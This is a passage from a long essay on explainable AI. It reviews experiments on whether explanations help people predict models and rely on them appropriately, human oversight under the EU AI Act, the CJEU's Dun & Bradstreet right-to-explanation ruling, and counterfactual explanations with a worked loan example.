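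Colin and colleagues also found that the maps with the best fidelity scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. The methods they compared differed in both fidelity and how complicated their maps looked, so they couldn't separate the two effects. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the later experiment by Baer and colleagues, which changed only the fidelity and found that it mattered, at least when the differences were large.

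A completely accurate explanation can also contain too much information for people to use. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess a model's price predictions for New York apartments. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. About 1,000 people saw a version with either two features or eight, and saw either the weights or only the predictions. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in this comparison. People guessed best when they saw the weights of the two-feature model and worst when they saw the weights of the eight-feature model. With eight features, people who saw only the predictions guessed better than those who also saw the weights. Another experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same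 result.

The people with the eight-feature model had everything they needed to calculate its predictions exactly, but few people will do eight multiplications to guess a price. In the music study by Kulesza and colleagues, the fullest explanations seemed to help, but people only had to describe the recommender, not do mental arithmetic. Whether more detail helps seems to depend on what people have to do with it.

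### Predicting without being able to explain

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the classifier used. Of the 23 who had predicted at least 80% of its decisions at full fidelity, only 12 named the real rule. Nine described something else, such as the trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. Those eleven predicted the classifier well but may not have understood it.

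They had clearly learned something, since they couldn't have done so well by guessing. Some may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Squiggles are hard to describe, and a person who wrote about a "trend" might have meant the rise towards a peak. The coding was also imprecise, as the two researchers who sorted the answers independently initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

Other participants may have learned to associate a certain look in the highlighted area with Class A without forming a correct belief about why. This is consistent with Speith and colleagues' view that people can sometimes predict a system without knowing the causes of its behavior. In Buschmeier's terms, these participants would have enabledness without comprehension.

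*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) is stricter, arguing that someone can simulate a process without understanding it. It cites John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Unlike him, these participants had to work out their rules from 20 examples, which seems closer to understanding, even if they couldn't say what the rules were.

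I think the answer depends on the goal. By the same standard as the twelve, the eleven understood this AI well enough to predict it with a heat map in front of them, but most of them didn't understand it well enough to tell anyone else how it works. An auditor who predicted a system perfectly but misreported which feature it relied on could lead its developers to repair something that wasn't broken. Even the people who named the rule depended on the map, since without it they would have had trouble telling which peak or valley counted.

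Some people also named the rule but failed to predict the classifier's decisions reliably. At full fidelity, 12 of the 14 people who named the rule predicted at least 80% of decisions. At 85% fidelity, only 8 of the 17 who named it did. Perhaps the other nine knew what to look for, but the map directed them to slightly the wrong place. The numbers are small, though, and someone who wrote only "peaks" could be credited with the rule without fully understanding it.

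### Asking people whether they understand

It would be much easier to ask people whether an explanation helped them. When Baer and colleagues did so, 59% of participants at full fidelity agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% and 55% fidelity, 40% and 37% still agreed, even though most people did little better than guessing. This isn't very surprising, given the illusion of explanatory depth.

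The researchers also checked whether people who gave higher ratings predicted better. At full fidelity they did to some extent, with correlations of .28 to .43 between accuracy and the five ratings, which covered qualities such as the explanations' helpfulness and completeness. At 85% fidelity, most of these correlations were already close to zero, even though some people in that group predicted very well. Within the full-fidelity group, ratings were related to accuracy only among people who scored 80% or more. That split left fewer than 30 people on each side, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

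If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by survey, because ratings would be informative only when the explanations were accurate, and the people giving the ratings usually can't check that. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) had reached a similar conclusion after testing five explanation methods on text and tabular data. People's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones helped them predict the model's behavior. Only two of the methods clearly helped, each in only some of the tests.

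### Reading too much into a clear explanation

People can also understand an explanation and still draw conclusions that it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on explanations of simple models that estimated the risk of a disease. The models were transparent, so every explanation was perfectly faithful and low fidelity could not have caused any mistakes.

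Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. For each one, they judged a statement that the explanation settled and another that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall. The chart might show that body mass index mattered a lot, but not whether a higher index raised or lowered the predicted risk. Someone who concluded from the chart that a higher index would raise the risk was relying on what they already believed about health.

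| Explanation | Correct about what it settled |
|---|---|
| Plot of how the prediction changes with two features | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself, as an equation or a tree | 50% |

People did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open. The right answer to half of the questions was "cannot infer", but participants chose it for fewer than two of the eight on average. They did best with counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39% recognised that the question was open. Participants who got all the settled statements right were no better at noticing the open ones. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who over-interpreted the explanation were significantly more confident than those who saw its limits.

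Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People found the plot and the bar chart easier than the counterfactual explanation, and over-interpreted them more. But they didn't over-interpret them significantly more than they over-interpreted the model itself, which was the hardest to understand. The study does establish that understanding an explanation doesn't protect people from over-generalising it. A designer could state the limits next to the chart, e.g. "This does not show whether a higher value raises or lowers your risk."

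### What a prediction score leaves out

Forward simulation usually wouldn't catch this kind of mistake, because it tests whether users can predict what the model will do, not what they wrongly believe about it. We also learn little from it about cases unlike the ones people practised on. Baer and colleagues generated their practice and test curves in the same way. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that in such conditions it is possible to predict a model by interpolating between familiar cases, without understanding the model's reasoning. The benchmark therefore uses test questions that differ systematically from the training questions.

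Predicting an AI's output is also easier than working out how to change it. In *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 participants predicted how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms, and altered one attribute to get a different classification. They were less accurate at the second task, which requires reasoning backwards from the result they want. Someone like Maria, who wants a loan, has to reason in the same way, so a good prediction score wouldn't show that an explanation had taught her what to change.

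The same study found that the best format depends on the data. A list of weights helped more with the wines, and a decision tree helped more with the mushrooms, where the attributes had less straightforward effects. People also found the tree harder to use from memory than with it in front of them. Tests that leave the explanation on the screen may therefore overstate what people can do once it is gone.

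Baer and colleagues' AI was never wrong about a curve's class, so their participants had no errors to catch. A real classifier can learn a bad rule, and a faithful explanation of that rule would help people predict the classifier's mistakes but might not help them recognize those predictions as mistakes. In the apartment study, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were no better than others at deciding when to follow it.

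## Deciding whether to follow a system's advice

A doctor who consults an AI system has to decide whether to follow its recommendation. She doesn't usually have to predict it, because it is already on her screen. There is a serious argument that she can make this decision responsibly without any understanding of how the system reached its conclusion, provided that someone has tested the system well.

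### Trusting a track record

The argument starts from medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people would call those doctors irresponsible, since they had good evidence that the drugs worked.

Doctors have also done harm by relying on explanations that sounded right. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped early because more of them were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. If plausible theories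 fail this often, a doctor seems better off relying on a tested result, even if she can't explain it, than on an untested explanation. A hospital that chooses a simple model over a more accurate opaque one exposes its patients to extra mistakes, so it should be able to say how the simple model benefits them.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this into a theory of justified trust, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff can justifiably believe that a dose is right without being able to follow the calculation.

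Evidence of reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. They can also look at how well similar earlier systems have worked, and ask experts to assess the results.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could replace this evidence. Suppose the hospital adds a second program that draws a heat map of what the first one relied on. The doctor now has to trust the heat map, which comes from a program that may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to treating a heat map as proof, but by their own standard, she could trust the map if someone had tested the second program and found it reliable.

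In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan also argues that people can often use algorithms responsibly without interpretability, and she wants researchers to concentrate on what interpretability is for. One of her reasons, as Pedeferri (2021) summarises it, is that the causes of an output are different from the reasons that would justify it. If someone explains her answer by telling you which of her neurons fired, you still don't know whether the answer is any good. Similarly, a doctor who could trace every step inside a diagnostic network might still be unable to tell whether the diagnosis is sensible. So even a complete understanding of the mechanism may not be enough to decide whether to follow a system's advice.

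### What a track record leaves out

A track record is an average, so a system can be much less accurate on some cases than its record suggests, as with the loan clerk's 82%. Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans, 900 from new machines and 100 from an old one. It gets 855 of the first group right (95%) but only 45 of the second (45%), which makes 90% overall. A doctor who knows only the overall figure will trust the system slightly too little on scans from the new machines and far too much on scans from the old one. To do better, she needs to know that the system is less accurate on the old machine's scans, but she doesn't need to know why.

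A record can also go out of date, as Páez warned. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a system that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and the system correctly treats their postcode as a warning sign. Five years after the factory closes, the extra risk has gone, but the system still overrates how serious these patients' cancers are, and some of them have surgery they don't need. The mistake is hard to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour nobody can see that it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal it. They add that aspirin works the same way from one decade to the next, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data.

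Knowing something about how the system worked might help here. A local doctor who saw the postcode on a list of important features could ask whether the factory was still open. But a list of features shows much less than the full mechanism, and most doctors wouldn't know to ask about a factory.

People can also use a well-tested model for a decision nobody tested it on. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that the models rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. But a doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Defenders of opaque models reply that we should approve each model only for the decisions it has been tested on, much as regulators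 approve a drug for particular illnesses. That seems right, but somebody first has to notice what the model predicts. The researchers noticed because a simpler model trained on the same data contained a readable rule that asthma lowers the risk.

Some advice also depends on value judgements. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a doctor whose system recommends a course of chemotherapy. If they can't find out whether the system favours a longer life over a less painful one, they can't tell whether the recommendation suits the patient. Durán and Jongsma had already suggested addressing this sort of worry by having the system rank several suitable treatments and having someone tell the patient about the risks of each. They blame the problem on the lack of choice, not the opacity. A list of options would help, though its order can also hide a value judgement.

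Durán and Jongsma deny that a justified belief settles what to do. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another thinks it safer to wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the algorithm and still disagree about the treatment.

The track-record argument has most trouble explaining what the doctor contributes. If all she knows is that the system is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then be right exactly as often as the system, and the hospital could get the same results without her. To improve on the system, she has to override it in the right cases, and she can't identify those cases from its average accuracy. Grote takes a middle position consistent with this in *The Allure of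 Simplicity*, where he considers the opacity of medical models a problem insofar as it could stop people from ensuring that a model works in new settings or from making good decisions with it.

### Appropriate reliance

The doctor needs a skill that researchers call appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that appropriate reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from how often someone follows the system. Someone who accepts everything a very accurate system says is only complying with it, even though she will do well.

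For example, a doctor might make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a system that is right in 70 of them. She sees only the system's predictions for these, then makes another 100 decisions with an explanation next to each prediction.

| | Right advice she follows (of 70) | Wrong advice she follows (of 30) | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 56 | 12 | 68 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
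| With explanations | 63 | 19 | 82 | 63 + 11 = 74 |

The explanations led her to follow the system in 14 more cases. The system was right in seven of them and wrong in the other seven, so her accuracy didn't change. If the hospital had counted only how often she followed the system, it might have thought the explanations were a success.

When there are more than two options, she also has to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Let *q* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that she follows, and *r* the share of wrong advice that she replaces with the correct answer. Then

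$$\text{accuracy} = q\,a + (1-q)\,r$$

If she always follows the system, *a* is 1 and *r* is 0, and her accuracy is *q*. To beat this, she has to correct more mistakes than she introduces, which gets harder as systems improve. A system that is right 95% of the time gives 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. Even if she always finds the correct answer when she rejects a wrong recommendation, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to raise her accuracy above the system's.

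Attempts to improve appropriate reliance have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured it objectively. They found that measures such as explanations had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they are weak evidence of how doctors or judges would behave.

### Experiments on explained advice

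In an early experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) compared people who decided alone, people who saw an AI's prediction, and people who also saw an explanation of it. Seeing the prediction tended to make people more accurate, but the experiment found no conclusive evidence that the explanation improved accuracy further. People had some ability to tell when the AI was right, and the explanations didn't significantly change that ability.

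Those explanations came from older methods. Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which people often find convincing. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations affect people's decisions. In the study, 320 people judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Each person saw a table of facts about an individual, such as age and education, and a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. For each task, one group saw only this, while the other three also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether they had been right.

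Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions (*p* = .44). The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, but they found no significant evidence of this. But the explanations affected how often people followed the model (*p* = .03). People who saw neutral explanations followed it significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because people didn't find them convincing.

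Marusich and colleagues then looked at why relying more on a fairly accurate model hadn't made people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed the model more when it was right than when it was wrong. As in the doctor's example, people who also saw explanations were less discerning, because they followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the one for right predictions. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating, but it accounts for both results of the planned analyses.

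The study agrees with a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite as showing that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, covered 44 studies from nine papers and reports that explanations were more effective with text than with tables of data. Nine papers is a small sample, and all of them predate current language models.

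### When explanations did help

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations made a large difference on one task and none on another. The participants in all three studies were university students with backgrounds in science or engineering, and they earned money for each correct answer.

Two of the studies used Raven's matrices, puzzles where a person works out the rule behind a grid of shapes and picks the missing shape from eight options. In the first, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heat map.

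| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made participants more accurate, but only the explanation made them more confident (*p* = .010), and it did not improve their accuracy further. Participants also relied heavily on their initial confidence. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if their confidence was at the lowest level, but only 36% of the time if it was at the highest. Relying on initial confidence makes sense as long as people know when they are likely to be wrong.

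In the second study, 100 people each attempted ten hard puzzles. Twenty worked alone, and four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the AI's probability for each option. The researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. The differences in error recovery between the groups were not significant (*p* = .055), so the study doesn't establish that probabilities are better for catching mistakes.

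These results give some support for relying on a system's track record. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 60%, and no group did meaningfully better. In this task, people would have lost almost nothing by ignoring the explanations and probabilities and following the AI.

The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six.

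| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they relied on it more appropriately. Accepting every answer would have given a score of 60%. Only this group scored higher than that, and the other three scored lower.

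The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically clear (*p* < .001). The figures on correcting the AI's mistakes are less certain. The paper reports an identical test statistic for group differences in accuracy and in correcting mistakes, so one of the two may be a copying error. Even the best group corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The study also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how well the students would have done alone.

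It is hard to say why the explanations worked for one task and not the other, because the studies also used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. The probabilities, for example, were of little use on the LSAT because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%.

### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. On this view, explaining how the AI reasoned is useful only if it helps the person do that.

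If an AI says that 8,051 is not a prime number, most people can't tell whether to believe it. If it adds that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone with a pencil can check. They learn nothing about the AI, but they no longer need to decide whether to trust it. If an AI predicts that a student will fail a course because of her many absences, the explanation is less useful. The absences may be real, but many students with as many absences pass, and nobody can verify the prediction until the course is over. Fok and Weld think that most decisions are more like the one about the student, and that no method of explanation can do much to make them easier to verify.

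The experiment by Marusich and colleagues fits the theory well. Participants made guesses about students and incomes from a table of facts, and the explanations could only use facts already in the table. The explanations gave people a reason to agree with the prediction but no way to check it, and people agreed more often without being right more often. The LSAT result also fits, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a person can check each step of an argument for an answer. An argument for a right answer should hold up, while an argument for a wrong one must contain a faulty step. That would explain why people followed more right answers and also corrected more wrong ones.

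The Raven's puzzles are harder to reconcile with the theory. They also contain everything needed to solve them, and someone who is told the rule should be able to check it against the grid, yet written explanations didn't help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning a verbal description back into a pattern of shapes may take too much mental effort. Fok and Weld could then say that people weren't able to verify these explanations. That may be true, but the theory can't be proved wrong if we call an explanation verifiable only after seeing that it helped. Researchers could test the theory by asking one group of people to mark each step of an explanation as right or wrong, then checking whether the explanations this group marked accurately are the ones that help a second group make decisions.

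The theory also doesn't explain why the expert's explanations on the LSAT helped so much less than the language model's, even though both were arguments in plain English about the same kind of question. They may have differed in length or detail, or in how easily a reader could find the flaw.

The strict form of the theory is probably too strong. The doctor who learns that a system does badly on scans from an old machine can use this to decide when to get a second opinion, although it doesn't verify any particular diagnosis. The word list that exposed the newsgroup classifier gave readers a good reason to stop relying on it, even though the list didn't show which posts the classifier had labelled correctly. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues more broadly that even approximate explanations can improve users' functional understanding of an opaque system and can make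 teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues also give an example of help that users don't need to check. They applied a simple rule to the answers from the second puzzle study. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its first choice a much higher probability than its second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Because they calculated this after the study, from existing answers, the rule might do worse on new puzzles. But the result suggests that knowing when a system is unsure can be more useful than an explanation of its reasoning, at least when the system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

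Fok and Weld argue that reliance can be judged by its outcome or by the strategy behind it. If a doctor follows a system that is right far more often than she is, and this time it is wrong, she over-relied on it judged by the outcome, but her strategy was reasonable. This distinction helps settle the dispute about track records. A good record over the relevant cases is enough to make following the system a reasonable strategy. To catch the cases where that strategy fails, the doctor needs more information, ideally a way to check the system's answer.

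If a user can check the answer, an explanation's fidelity matters less than it does when she is trying to predict the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations that don't match a model's actual process can give people unjustified confidence in its answers. This is a danger when people take the explanation on trust. But a valid argument for an answer shows that the answer is right even if the model reached it some other way. To follow the argument, a person needs to know the subject. The students could check the logic of an LSAT question, but few of them could have checked a radiologist's reasoning about a scan, however much they knew about neural networks.

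### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware that they might rely on it too much, and to override or stop it. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate in the circumstances.

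Capacities and limitations are different from inner workings. An overseer may know that a system misses small bleeds in the brain and performs badly on scans from an old machine. She can learn both limitations from test results without knowing what happens inside the network. Conversely, the programmer of the bank's loan program knows its inner workings completely but doesn't know how often the people it approves fail to repay. So Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to know the mechanism. But someone may have to examine the mechanism to discover a limitation, as with the rule about asthma.

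The Act was originally due to apply these duties from August 2026 to systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who has to comply can check the dates in the current text of the Act.

The Article doesn't explain how to make oversight work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework that came out of a meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. It can do this in three ways, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it well enough to outperform both the system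 alone and people alone. The students with explanations on the LSAT may have reached the third level, but we can't tell because no group worked unaided.

In the framework, overseers monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. To monitor it, they must have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill, and an action that is feasible at that moment. A radiologist might understand that a system is unreliable for certain patients but have no time to review its reports or no permission to change them. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do it.

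They also divide oversight among people who need to know different things. A radiologist corrects the report on a particular patient. Developers look for gradual changes across many patients and retrain the system if necessary, and compliance officers make sure the hospital meets its legal obligations. This division would help with the closed factory. A surgeon could not tell from her own patients that the system had begun to overestimate the risk in one postcode, but someone who compared its ratings with results over several years might.

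Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses of AI: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared the job of overseeing the system, so each might leave it to the other. This suggests that the template is useful for finding gaps on paper, though nobody has yet shown that it reduces harmful decisions.

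An overseer also needs more than understanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions proposed by Sarah Sterz and others: an overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise and reduce the risks, be in control of her own actions (not exhausted or drunk, for example), and want to do the job properly.

Faas and colleagues also ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes to check the grades on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test individually, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They were happier with approaches such as working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and then looking for points it had awarded unjustly. The workshops didn't measure which approach caught more errors.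 But knowing where a system tends to go wrong helps an overseer who can't check everything decide where to look.

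## Explaining a refusal to the person refused

A person refused by an AI system usually sees only her own case and often gets no reasons, whereas an overseer who suspects a mistake can compare the case with hundreds of others. European law entitles the person to an explanation in some circumstances. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which arose from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

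### The phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

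The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that she couldn't work out from this how the company had arrived at her score. The company still told her nothing more. When she asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, the council decided that the company had done enough, so she went back to court.

There were also signs that the explanation was false. The information CK received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. If she had believed the explanation, she would have understood the refusal less well than before.

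The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

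### What the Court decided

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them was made. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of her data the company used.

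Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough on its own. The Court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complex.

The Court reasoned from the purpose of the explanation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people can give their view of a solely automated decision and contest it, and they can't fully use these rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. This reasoning resembles the means-end argument and partly addresses Buchholz's complaint that the regulation's transparency rules are vague. It also limits how far a company can simplify, since it has to describe what it actually did. If the company told CK one result and used another, it has to explain the difference.

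The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result, but it didn't say this would always be enough.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data has to show the material to a court or the data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that normally denied people access to their data if that access would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion.

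### Saying what would have changed the result

The Court's remark about different data resembles an older academic proposal. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Buchholz's example of the applicant who needed £45,000 comes from their paper. They started from three things a person might want: to understand why she got the decision, to have grounds to contest it, and to know what to change to get a better result.

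They argued that none of these aims requires an explanation of the model's inner workings. Most people might get nothing from such an explanation anyway, because a large network can have more than ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. They wanted companies to offer counterfactuals even though they believed the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a reading the Court has since disagreed with.

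To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues search for data that would get the desired result while differing as little as possible from the person's own:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the person's actual data, *x*′ is the altered data, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered data, and *y*′ is the score she needs. The first term is therefore a penalty for missing the target, and *λ* sets how heavy the penalty is. In practice, the researchers solve the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of *λ* until the score is close enough to *y*′. The second term is the distance between the altered data and the real data:

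$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

The sum runs over the features *k*, such as income and debt. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which measures how much a feature varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on that feature. Adding up the differences without squaring them tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which makes the answers easier to read.

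Imagine a bank that scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt from their income, both in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. Lena earns €30,000 and owes €8,000, so she scores 30 − 2 × 8 = 14, and the bank refuses her. It would have approved her if she had earned €36,000 or owed €5,000.

To compare these changes, we need the MAD of each feature. If five earlier applicants earned 20, 28, 38, 48 and 60, the median is 38. Their distances from it are 18, 10, 0, 10 and 22, and the median of those distances, 10, is the MAD for income. Let's say the same calculation for debt gives 2.

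| Change | Plain distance | Distance divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Income from €30,000 to €36,000 | 6 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 |
| Debt from €8,000 to €5,000 | 3 | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |

The formula selects a change in income. With *λ* = 0.1 the result is €35,500, where the score is 19.5, because the penalty for falling half a point short is too small to justify a further change. With *λ* = 1 the result is €35,950, and with *λ* = 10 it is €35,995. The bank would round this up and tell Lena that it would have approved her with an income of €36,000. With plain distances, it would have told her about her debt instead.

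Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and LSAT scores. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, one counterfactual raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4, and another lowered a student's average to −1.6. When they divided by MAD, the counterfactuals changed the LSAT scores but not the earlier grades. The network was the same in both cases, so the explanation a person gets depends partly on the choice of distance measure, which is unrelated to how the model works.

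### Getting a different result next time

A counterfactual seems best suited to the last of the three aims, but the nearest one isn't necessarily the most useful. The formula treats a €6,000 raise as a small change because incomes vary a lot between applicants. It doesn't account for how hard the raise would be for Lena to get, and she might find it much easier to pay off €3,000 of debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that no single measure of difficulty suits everyone, since some people can easily find a better-paid job while others would find it easier to go back to education.

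Some changes are impossible. A rejected job applicant can't act on being told that she would have got an interview if she were three years younger. A company could limit its explanations to features that people can change, but those changes can still have side effects, as when Buchholz's applicant changes jobs to earn more.

The advice can also go out of date, even if it is completely faithful to the model that refused Lena. If she takes two years to reach €36,000, the bank may by then have raised its cut-off to 25, and her new score of 20 won't be enough. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals can guide future behaviour if the model changes little, or if the company keeps using the old model for people it has already refused. They also suggest that a company could agree by contract to approve someone who meets the stated conditions within a certain time.

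To contest a past decision, a person needs counterfactuals from the model that made it, even if the company has since replaced that model. The company therefore has to calculate the counterfactuals when it makes the decision, or keep a copy of the model.

### Contesting the refusal

A person who is refused may assume the decision was correct and ask what to change, or may think something went wrong and contest it. Huang and Grote argue that these aims usually call for different counterfactuals. The features that could reveal discrimination, such as race or sex, are mostly hard to change, so a company that reports only changeable features leaves out the evidence a person would need to contest a refusal. In their view, someone who would have got an interview if she were white, with everything else the same, has grounds to demand a review, even if another year of experience would also have got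 her the interview.

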